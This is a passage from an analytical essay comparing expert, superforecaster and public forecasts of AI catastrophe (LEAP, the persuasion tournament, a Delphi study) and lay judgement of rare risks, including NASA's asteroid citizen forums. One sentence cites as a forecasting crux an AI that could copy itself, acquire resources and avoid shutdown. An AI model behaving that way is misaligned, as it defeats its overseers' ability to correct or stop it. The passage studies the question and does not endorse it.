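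The two indexes give different results because mean severity treats every step on the scale as equal. A risk that is certain to be "severe" scores 4, and so does a risk with an even chance of being "substantial" or "catastrophic", since the average of 3 and 5 is 4. But in the first case at most a million people die, while in the second there is a 50% chance that more than a million do, possibly everyone. Someone mainly worried about huge disasters should therefore use the chance of catastrophe to rank risks. However, that index ignores all harm below the threshold and treats a million deaths the same as human extinction. Choosing between the indexes is a value judgement, much like choosing the exponent a for risks A and B.

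Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, picked by 26.8% of experts, only about twice the 12.5% expected if they had picked at random. The next most common were power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), loss of consensus reality (21.6%), and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth on severity.

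Part of that mismatch may come from differences in who answered. All the experts could pick any risk as a top concern, but they rated severity only for risks they said they knew about. The number who claimed expertise ranged from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm. The severity ranking therefore compares answers from different groups, and there were no seed questions to test whether one group's 12% meant the same as another's.

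The researchers point out that the study also does not cover which remedies work or what they cost. A finance ministry would need to know both to turn the ranking into a budget.

### The 2022 persuasion tournament

In 2022, Philip Tetlock and other researchers who later formed the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to find out whether people who disagreed about existential risks could change each other's minds. The tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and existential risk in general.

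The participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts before joining mixed teams to debate the questions. Finally, they read the arguments of another mixed team. The organisers offered prizes for persuasive reasoning and for accuracy on short-run questions. Accuracy prizes would come too late for long-run questions, so the organisers instead rewarded participants for predicting what other groups would say. This gives participants a reason to think hard, but it doesn't reward them for being right.

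*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap.

About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may not have been typical even of those who signed up.

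### The adversarial collaboration

The institute then ran a smaller and more intensive experiment called an adversarial collaboration. In this kind of study, people who disagree work together to find out why. In 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading the same material, talking to experts and questioning each other. Rosenberg and colleagues describe the project in *Belief Updating in AI-Risk Debates*.

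The worried group and the sceptics estimated the probability that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, so the worried group's final median was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

The organisers chose these people because they disagreed, so the 20% figure does not represent the views of AI experts in general. The experiment is more useful for ruling out two explanations of the disagreement. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly everything by 2100, so the sceptics did not doubt that AI would become powerful. They also thought a bad outcome was possible. When the question covered the next thousand years and also counted a large fall in population or wellbeing, the sceptics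 put the probability at 30% and the worried group put it at 40%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how quickly things could go wrong and whether people would have time to respond.

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions about nearer-term events whose answers would bring the two sides closer together. The best one was whether, before 2030, evaluators would find an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would on average close only about a twentieth of the gap.

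### What the tournament forecasts scored

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability they gave to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

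| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on these four questions, but all four depended on how fast language models would improve, so they count as rather fewer than four independent tests. Calleo found the same kind of dependence in seed questions. The experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about green technology, where both groups expected too much. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had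 forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Perhaps experts expect more progress in their own field than outsiders do, and in AI this happened to be right.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

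That result is a strong reason not to ask untrained citizens for probabilities. It is weaker evidence against lay deliberation, because these people had no briefing, heard no experts and discussed nothing with each other. The professionals did not do well either. Individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

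The correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about the various long-run risks were all close to zero, so accuracy did not show whose long-run fears to trust, as the researchers had hoped it would. Giving more weight to the accurate forecasters, as Cooke's model does, would therefore have left the estimates of AI extinction roughly unchanged. Sceptics can't dismiss the worried experts as bad forecasters, though those experts' better guesses about benchmarks don't prove their case either. But 38 questions, few of them about AI, are a noisy measure of skill, and noise pushes any correlation towards zero, so the study could have missed a real link.

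### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's current project avoids some of these problems by surveying the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts that includes highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at frontier AI companies and policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects, selection bias and anchoring as the usual weaknesses of expert surveys, and says a repeated panel may help separate real changes of mind from noise.

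In the first three survey waves, in 2025, the public expected slower progress than the experts on most questions. The median expert predicted generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public predicted 10%. Experts gave a 32% chance that AI would matter at least as much as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution, and the public gave 22%. Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and computer scientists did not differ systematically from economists or policy experts.

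The panel turned to catastrophe in its ninth wave, in May and June 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters, often pictured as less worried than experts, gave a higher estimate of 70%. The public gave 35%.

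For a much larger disaster, in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the survey asked for separate forecasts depending on how fast AI progresses up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
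| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are the experts' medians. Splitting the question by scenario lets readers apply their own view of how fast AI is moving. Leaving aside the middle scenario, someone who gives the rapid one a 25% chance gets a 4% risk of catastrophe by 2100, and someone who gives it a 75% chance gets 8%. The figures for 2030 run from 0.08% to 1%, which covers nearly all of the range in which the order of risks A and B was in dispute.

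The public is worried about AI despite its lower forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, in the eighth wave, 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts. The public was also much more likely than experts to think that AI would make people worse at solving problems and making hard decisions. A ranking of risks based only on forecasts of deaths and economic losses would miss most of that worry.

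The latest wave, the tenth, ran in June and July 2026 and covers the benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the results. The median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. The median expert also expects American life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress.

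The last two waves together allow a rough calculation. Moving from slow to rapid progress raises the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 by 8 percentage points. If that catastrophe kills at least 800 million people, the extra risk amounts to at least 64 million expected deaths. Saving 1.15 million people a year from the three diseases would take about 56 years to offset this. The calculation is rough because it multiplies medians and leaves out the ten extra years of life, which could easily outweigh everything it includes. Better numbers would still not be enough to decide whether people should accept such a gamble, or who may accept it for them.

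### A disputed question

LEAP also shows how easily a forecast's meaning can change when it is reported. The first report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But the experts had estimated what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of events.

The two can be very different. Suppose an expert is sure that progress will be moderate but also that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. The correct answer to the survey question is then 23%, although the expert thinks there is no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid". Another expert who expects the panel to be unanimous, and is 23% confident that it will choose "rapid", would also answer 23%.

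Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum spotted the mistake within days. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected both the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, so that they now give the result in the terms of the question. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, made a related complaint about the fifth wave. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that a summary had called superforecasters "bullish" about AI forecasting when the full report was more nuanced. The company has an obvious interest in that question, but the summary's wording matters because ministers tend to read the summary.

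### Forecasts that 2026 overtook

Several of LEAP's forecasts about AI capabilities are already out of date. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of experts expected a score of 90% or more by then. Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had reached 94% by September 2026.

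The median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, of which people had solved one. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to another, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. This is consistent with the median forecast, but a quarter of the experts had given less than a 30% chance, and few can have expected a solution within a year or so. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in which the median date for such a result was about 2054.

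In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task that an AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. By early May, while the survey was still open, METR, which runs the benchmark, had published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, exceeding the public's median forecast for the end of the year.

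Another forecast shows how much can depend on a definition. In the ninth wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models.

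Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. He sits on the LEAP panel and had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so he has reason to favor this conclusion. But he also scores his own forecasts, including a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

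Nearly all the misses were about what AI can do. Most forecasters had expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. Harm is also an effect on the world, and it depends on what attackers, companies and governments do with the technology. The record is therefore a good reason to give more weight to LEAP's rapid scenario, but much weaker evidence on whether 10% is the right chance of catastrophe within it.

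### Why nobody can score the tails

Forecasters can't discover errors in their estimates of catastrophic risk as quickly as errors in their benchmark forecasts. If an event has a 1% chance of happening in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. Ruling out a 1% rate with 95% confidence therefore takes 299 trials without an event, and ruling out a 0.1% rate takes 2,995.

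Nuclear engineers had thousands of reactor-years of data, enough to test at least the upper end of Rasmussen's range. Forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2100 can be tested against only one century. The chance of a safe century is 99% if the true risk is 1%, and 99.9% if it is 0.1%. Someone who began by thinking the two risk figures equally likely would, after a safe century, give the lower one a probability of 50.2%. Even with the wider gap in the adversarial collaboration, between 20% and 0.12%, a safe century would raise the probability of the sceptics' figure from an initial 50% to only about 56%.

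Scoring rules give forecasters little incentive to refine their estimates of unlikely catastrophes. Under the usual squared-error score, a forecaster who said 1% loses 0.0001 points if the catastrophe doesn't happen, and one who said 0.1% loses 0.000001. The scores differ by only about one ten-thousandth of a point, even though the estimates differ tenfold.

A partial remedy is to ask about smaller disasters. An event that kills 50 people is far more likely to happen within the forecasters' lifetimes, and LEAP's experts put a 25% chance on one happening by 2031, if they expect one at all. Forecasters who do well on such events may understand the larger ones better, but this is an assumption. People who are good at predicting industrial accidents and hacked power grids may have no special insight into whether an AI could kill a billion people. The cruxes in the adversarial collaboration were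 another attempt at the same thing, and even the best of them helped only a little.

### Who the experts are and who pays them

Critics of these numbers usually start with selection bias. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to study its dangers and to answer a long survey about them. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 experts through their database and nominations from colleagues, and 163 completed the survey. The rest of the panel came through open self-nomination and professional networks. The researchers accept that their experts may be more worried than the wider field, and that having experts rate only their own speciality may raise the figures further. About 79% of the panel came from North America or Europe.

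Knowledge and worry are hard to separate, though. Experts may worry about engineered pathogens because worried people enter the field, or because learning about pathogens makes people worried. Excluding these experts would also exclude most people who know the subject. LEAP's approach seems better, since it recruited people policymakers would probably consult anyway, including economists with no particular stake in AI risk, and compared them with superforecasters. It still depends on volunteers, and superforecasters earned their title on questions mostly settled within about a year, which is weak evidence of how well they can judge the next 75 years.

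The other common objection concerns financial conflicts of interest. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study and reviewed its design, and at least two of the participating authors work there. The researchers state that the bank had no influence on the data or the analysis. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has also funded a great deal of AI safety research, helped fund LEAP. A safety researcher's grants may depend on the risk seeming large, while a company may want its products to look harmless to regulators and powerful to investors.

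There are some decent replies to the concern about conflicts of interest. Saeri and colleagues collected the answers anonymously and published their data, so anyone can reanalyse it. Only nine of their experts said they worked for a frontier AI company, too few to move most of the averages far. The Forecasting Research Institute has published sceptics' estimates as prominently as those its funder might be expected to agree with. Having an interest also doesn't prove that someone is wrong. The company leaders had the most to gain from exaggerating, but on Todd's account they were the most accurate about capabilities.

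### The same word for different disasters

Differences in definition probably matter more than either of these objections. The studies ask about very different things:

| Study | Event caused by AI | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Human extinction | 2100 | Experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | Extinction or permanent collapse | 2100 | Worried group 20%, sceptics 0.12% |
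| Delphi study, 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 2030 | 21.5% for dangerous capabilities |
| LEAP, 2026 | Over 10% of humanity killed within five years | 2030 | Experts 0.08% (slow progress), 1% (rapid) |
| LEAP, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% |

The Delphi figure is more than 20 times LEAP's for the same year, even with rapid progress. Saeri and colleagues attribute the gap between their estimates and those of earlier tournaments to their lower threshold of a million deaths, compared with roughly 800 million, or 10% of humanity. The thresholds do differ, but that can't explain the whole gap. LEAP's smaller event has a far lower death threshold than the Delphi study and about the same monetary threshold. Yet multiplying the LEAP experts' 62% for that event by their one-in-four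 chance of an early date gives only about 16% by 2031, less than the Delphi panel gave to dangerous capabilities alone.

Some of the remaining difference comes from how the answers were combined. Saeri and colleagues report averages, while LEAP reports medians. A few very worried experts probably pulled the averages up, since the Delphi panel disagreed most about the probability of the catastrophic level.

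The Delphi scale also covers harms that build up gradually. A slow loss of privacy or democracy can count as catastrophic, and perhaps so can financial losses that accumulate over years. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Even with slow AI progress, LEAP's median expert expects $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. Only part of this is due to AI, but five such years would total well over $100 billion without any single disaster. After a pilot, Saeri and colleagues raised their financial threshold from $10 billion because some AI risks were exceeding that figure every year. A minister who hears of a 21.5% chance of catastrophe will probably picture a million deaths, but the experts may have had a very different kind of harm in mind.

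## Lay judgement of rare catastrophes, from asteroids to AI

Ordinary citizens who heard of a 21.5% chance of catastrophe would probably picture much the same thing as the minister. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people judge rare dangers, and their results give plenty of support to those who doubt that citizens should help set priorities for AI. There is less evidence on whether people make the same mistakes after a day or more of briefings and discussion, which is what matters for a mini-public.

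### Tornadoes, botulism and stroke

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. They told one group, as a starting point, that car accidents killed about 50,000. These were some of that group's typical estimates:

| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | about 180 |
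| Tornadoes | 90 | about 560 |
| Diabetes | about 39,000 | about 1,500 |
| Stroke | about 209,000 | about 7,100 |

Strokes killed about 100,000 times as many people as botulism, a rare kind of food poisoning, but people's estimates implied a ratio of only about 40. They also gave too much weight to dramatic causes. They thought tornadoes killed slightly more people than asthma, which in fact killed about 20 times as many. Newspapers report most tornado deaths and hardly any asthma deaths, so tornadoes come to mind more easily.

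Careless guessing alone would explain some of the flattening, because a guess about a cause that kills two people a year can be too high by hundreds but too low by only two, which pushes the average up. People also ranked the causes roughly correctly, and a briefing that gives the true figures can correct most of the remaining error. For AI catastrophes there are no true figures to give, and the many films about them may influence people's estimates.

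### Why nuclear power worried people more than X-rays

Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes a study in which students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Both groups ranked nuclear power first, while fifteen people who worked in risk assessment ranked it 20th. The risk assessors ranked X-rays 7th, and the League members ranked them 22nd.

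To find out why, Slovic and other researchers had people rate hazards on features besides the number of deaths. Dread mattered most. People dreaded a hazard if it seemed uncontrollable, could kill many at once and fell on those who did not benefit from it. The more they dreaded it, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Unfamiliarity was a separate factor, covering hazards that are new, invisible or slow to do harm. Frontier AI has nearly all of these features.

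The League members and students also estimated how many people each of the 30 hazards would kill in an average year. Both groups gave nuclear power the lowest figure, but they expected it to kill far more people in a disastrous year. So the public was not just wrong about nuclear power. Both groups knew that reactors killed few people in most years, and they took "risk" to mean more than deaths in an average year.

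Slovic defends lay judgement by arguing that it is sensible to consider more than the number of deaths. Suppose that two factories each kill ten people a year. One kills its own workers, who know the danger and get extra pay for it, and the other kills children who live downwind. Most people would close the second factory first, and they would not be wrong about the facts.

Acting on this defence can lead to more deaths, however. If the same money could prevent one death from a dreaded hazard or five from a hazard people fear less, a government that follows the public's dread leaves four more people to die. Some people would accept that, but others would be horrified to learn that their fears had this effect. Opinion polls seldom show respondents these consequences, whereas a panel has time to consider them.

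The comparison with experts is also weaker than its fame suggests. The fifteen professionals included a lawyer and a geographer, and most of the 30 hazards lay outside any one person's field. Rowe and Wright reviewed such studies in 2001 and found little good evidence that experts judge risks more accurately than the public.

### When the probability drops out

Lay people have more trouble with probability. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that strong emotion makes people think about how bad an outcome would be and forget how unlikely it is. He asked law students what they would pay to remove a small cancer risk from their drinking water. With a plain description of the cancer, they offered an average of $71 to remove a one-in-a-million risk and $194 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk. With a gruesome description, they offered $133 and $241. To remove a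 risk ten times as large, students thus offered less than three times as much with the plain description and less than twice as much with the gruesome one.

Rottenstreich and Hsee had found a starker version in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). Their typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, the typical participant would pay $1 and $18, which is close to what the odds imply.

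These were small experiments with imaginary money, and Sunstein's students did offer more for the larger risk. But complete probability neglect would remove p from the score used to compare risks A and B, leaving only the death toll. Risk A would then come first even if its probability were one in a trillion, and better expert estimates of p would not change the ranking.

### The last fifth of humanity

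Some AI specialists care far more about extinction than about any smaller disaster, because extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested whether the public agrees in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), a set of studies with about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst. The researchers then asked which difference was bigger, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead, or the one between 80% dead and everyone dead. In the standard version, only about 23% of those who had given this ranking chose the difference between 80% dead and everyone dead.

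This might look like a failure of imagination, but it is what one gets by counting deaths, since 80% is four times as many people as 20%. With the exponent a from the formula for risks A and B, killing the last fifth is worse than killing the first four-fifths only if

1 − 0.8^a > 0.8^a

which requires an a above about 3.1. Nobody who counts only present lives is likely to choose an exponent that high. The specialists' view depends on the value of future people, which is an ethical question that knowledge of AI doesn't answer. When the researchers put their question to a small group of people devoted to preventing human extinction, a large majority did think extinction uniquely bad.

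The public's answer also changed easily. About 44% thought extinction uniquely bad when the question was about zebras, and about 47% did when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. The share also rose when the researchers reminded participants of the long-term consequences, and it became a clear majority when survival would lead to a very good future. Most people were evidently thinking about the immediate deaths until something drew their attention elsewhere. Including or omitting a paragraph about future generations in a panel's briefing could therefore change how its members rank the risks.

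### Whether expertise or discussion helps

Experts share some of these weaknesses. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters about the coming year. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations, and they typically answered 0.14%. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off, and they typically answered 0.47%. The second estimate should have been no higher than the first, which also covered breaks without an invasion, but the more detailed story was easier to imagine. Forecasters who read a vivid scenario of an AI takeover before giving a probability may well make the same mistake.

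Framing affects doctors too. In a 1982 study by McNeil and colleagues, 84% of doctors preferred surgery for lung cancer when they read that 90% of patients survived the first month, but only 50% did when they read that 10% died.

Specialists still know more than citizens and are better at estimating p. In the persuasion tournament, the public's forecasts were far worse than the experts'. But both groups share the bias, so a government can't escape these errors just by asking people with better credentials.

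Discussion sometimes reduces biases in judgement. James Druckman (2004) gave several hundred people problems that differed only in wording, such as whether outcomes were described as lives saved or lives lost. The wording influenced people much less if they had first talked in a group whose members had read different versions. Discussion helped less when everyone in the group had read the same version. But Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996) reviewed research on group judgement and found that groups reduce some biases and amplify others. Groups do best when one member can show the rest the right answer. If most members share a mistake and nobody can prove it wrong, discussion tends to strengthen it. This is a risk for lay groups judging AI catastrophe, because most questions about it have no answer that a member could prove to the others.

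### Two hundred people and an asteroid

In November 2014, NASA tried lay deliberation on large asteroid impacts, which are very rare but could kill everyone. It worked with ECAST, a network of universities, science museums and policy groups that organises participatory technology assessment. *Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues, 2015) describes two one-day forums, one with 98 people in Phoenix on 8 November and one with 88 in Boston a week later.

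The organisers advertised through the press, social media and Craigslist, and offered $100 for the day. They chose participants from 286 applicants in Phoenix and 180 in Boston to match each state's population as closely as they could, and gave low priority to people who worked in aerospace or belonged to space groups. This kept out most enthusiasts, but participants were not randomly selected, and the sample was skewed. About 58% had a university degree, compared with 28% of Americans in the census figures the organisers used. Only 12% called themselves conservative, compared with 40% nationally, and few were over 65.

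The day began with a planetarium show. Participants then sat at tables of six to eight with a trained facilitator and considered four subjects: how to find dangerous asteroids, how to stop one, which of two asteroid missions NASA should fly, and how to go to Mars. For each subject they watched a short video, discussed it, sent questions to NASA experts and voted individually. The sessions on planetary defence lasted 90 minutes each and the others an hour each.

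To find asteroids, 88% of participants chose telescopes in space over the existing network or a larger one on the ground. This was the easiest choice of the day, because participants had no budget and didn't have to give up anything else to pay for the telescopes. The briefing priced each space telescope at several hundred million dollars, and 18 of the 27 tables mentioned cost in their plans, but only three asked whether the money existed or where it would come from. If citizens are to set priorities and not just express wishes, they have to be made to give up some things for others.

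### Voting for the bomb

In the session on stopping an asteroid, participants could choose civil defence, a spacecraft that rams the asteroid, a nuclear explosion, or a "gravity tractor", a spacecraft that flies alongside for years and slowly pulls the asteroid off course. They could pick several or do nothing. The organisers varied the asteroid's size, how soon it would arrive and how likely it was to hit.

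| Asteroid | Chance of impact | Nuclear explosion | Ramming | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–100 metres, 4 years away | 75% | 57% | 67% | 4% |
| 25–100 metres, 4 years away | 25% | 41% | 62% | 6% |
| Continental disaster, 20 years away | 50% | 73% | 60% | 2% |
| Continental disaster, 20 years away | 10% | 41% | 49% | 21% |
| "Planet-killer", 20 years away | 50% | 75% | 44% | 6% |
| "Planet-killer", 20 years away | 10% | 70% | 48% | 6% |

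These votes are a fairly good test of probability neglect. Participants did respond to probability when the asteroid threatened a continental disaster. Cutting the chance of impact from 50% to 10% reduced support for a nuclear explosion by 32 points and made doing nothing about ten times as popular. With a planet-killer, the same cut made almost no difference to the votes.

The planet-killer votes have a simpler explanation than the probability neglect Sunstein might see in them. A 10% chance of killing seven billion people amounts to 700 million expected deaths, which already justifies almost any defence, so a 50% chance could hardly justify much more. The order of the questions may also have contributed. People who considered the planet-killer started at 10%, while those who considered the continental disaster started at 50%. Anyone who had already voted to use a nuclear explosion against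 the planet-killer at 10% had no reason to drop it when the chance rose to 50%.

Participants' willingness to use nuclear weapons surprised the organisers, because Americans generally dislike nuclear technology. Support rose to 86% for an asteroid of 500 to 1,000 metres with a 75% chance of hitting in four years. Many people agreed reluctantly. David Gamez, a participant in Phoenix, recalls in *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that he worried about fallout while his table wanted to "nuke this thing", and that he slowly came to agree. A few refused on ethical grounds even when the whole planet was at stake. One participant suggested ramming the asteroid with more and bigger spacecraft instead.

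The majority's choice was also technically sound. A National Research Council committee had concluded in *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) that nuclear explosions were the only practical defence then available against asteroids more than a kilometre wide. The participants' briefing included a similar point, so they deserve credit for using the information rather than discovering it. Dread of nuclear technology, which had put reactors at the top of the League members' list, did not stop them from making this choice.

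The participants handled the arithmetic less well. Tomblin and colleagues found that people used the percentages as figures of speech more than as quantities. One participant wrote that a lower chance of impact made a strategy "even more certain". The researchers also listed as a misunderstanding the comment that, since no option was certain to work, using three together would raise the chance of success. But that comment is correct, as long as the three don't interfere with each other. If three independent defences each have a 50% chance of working, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one works.

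### What worried the participants

Participants wrote down many unprompted objections when explaining their votes on the 4-year asteroid. Tomblin and colleagues sorted these into 28 kinds, 18 of which were not in the briefing. People asked what would happen if a rocket carrying a nuclear device failed at launch, or if a mission only partly worked. They wanted to know whether the asteroid was solid or a pile of rubble, since a blast might affect the two differently. Another concern was how a regional alert would affect property values. Some people mistakenly feared that radioactive pieces would fall to Earth, although the experts had explained that the explosion would be too far away for that.

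Much of the discussion was about who should be in charge. In the session on finding asteroids, where participants could support more than one option, 61% supported an American-led international partnership and 57% an international consortium that included NASA. After considering impact scenarios, they moved towards the consortium, which 62% to 76% supported, depending on the scenario. Support for private industry fell from 35% to 10% for the 4-year asteroid. Tomblin and colleagues suggest that nuclear weapons explain much of the shift. Of the 27 written comments on governance for the 4-year asteroid, 26 were about the nuclear option, and in most of those the writer foresaw conflict between countries.

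Sue Hakala, another participant in Phoenix, later remembered more agreement than the ballots show. She told Issues in Science and Technology eight years afterward that every table had said NASA should do the job, not a private company. On the ballots, about 30% of those who considered the planet-killer wanted private industry among the leaders, and only about 18% wanted NASA to work alone.

### A boulder or a whole asteroid

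Only one of the forum's questions, about the Asteroid Redirect Mission, concerned a pending decision. NASA planned to bring some asteroid material into orbit around the Moon, where astronauts could study it. Under option A, a spacecraft would capture a whole asteroid about ten metres wide in a bag. Under option B, it would pick up a boulder of one to three metres from a much bigger asteroid. NASA expected each option to cost less than $1.25 billion.

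The participants preferred option B, the boulder, by 76% to 24%. The margin was much larger in Boston (91% to 9%) than in Phoenix (62% to 38%). Supporters of option B said it gave NASA more control over what it collected, used better-proven technology and would help with later trips to Mars. Many also liked that the boulder's extra mass would let NASA test a stronger gravity tractor. Supporters of option A wanted a bigger sample or hoped the bag could also collect space junk.

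Participants might have given planetary defence less weight on another day. They had spent the whole morning on dangerous asteroids, and the organisers' briefing had described option B as more useful against them. Tomblin and colleagues acknowledge that the morning session may have influenced the afternoon session.

Participants also rated how acceptable various setbacks would be, from 1 (acceptable) to 5 (unacceptable). Injuries during the exploration of Mars averaged 2.1 and deaths 2.9, but launching a crew without fully tested life support in order to leave sooner averaged 4.3. Participants found deaths in a dangerous undertaking much easier to accept than cutting corners on safety. AI companies racing to release models might want to know whether the public feels the same way about them, though Mars astronauts are volunteers and most people who would bear the risks from AI are not.

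### Whether NASA listened

NASA received the results in December 2014 and announced in March 2015 that it had chosen the boulder. The people involved disagree about how much the forums contributed. Jason Kessler, who ran the asteroid programme that paid for them, says in Issues in Science and Technology that the results were not among the decision criteria, but that NASA's leaders asked for a summary as extra information. Lindley Johnson, NASA's planetary defence officer, says the agency had been struggling with the choice and that public support was "maybe what pushed it over the threshold", though not the deciding factor. Johnson had also expected the public to choose the boulder, which he thought was the logical option. If he was right about that, the forums mostly made NASA more confident in a choice it was already inclined to make.

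*ASU-led partnership engages citizens in NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (2015), published by the organisers' university in ASU News, suggests a link between the forum and NASA's decision by noting that NASA picked the mission participants had favoured by a wide margin. NASA's own announcement, which SpaceRef reposted as *Innovative Study Supports Asteroid Initiative, Journey To Mars*, says only that managers saw the results before choosing. According to Brookings' *NASA considers public values in its Asteroid Initiative*, whose author had written a paper with one of ECAST's founders, the forum allowed NASA to call its decision "socially robust" as well as technically sound.

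Keith Cowing, a former NASA employee who runs the website NASA Watch, was much less impressed. In *NASA Pays For Decision Making Advice On A Decision It Already Made*, Cowing (2015) complained that the public's advice came too late. He was wrong about the choice between A and B, because NASA had seen early results before it chose, as he then added himself. His better objection was about whether the mission was worth flying at all. Many planetary scientists and members of Congress doubted that it was, and Cowing wanted to know whether the participants had seen any of their criticism. Kessler confirms that his team was determined to discuss how to capture an asteroid and to avoid "why" or "what", so the citizens could choose between a bag and a robotic arm but not whether to fly the mission, which NASA had already decided.

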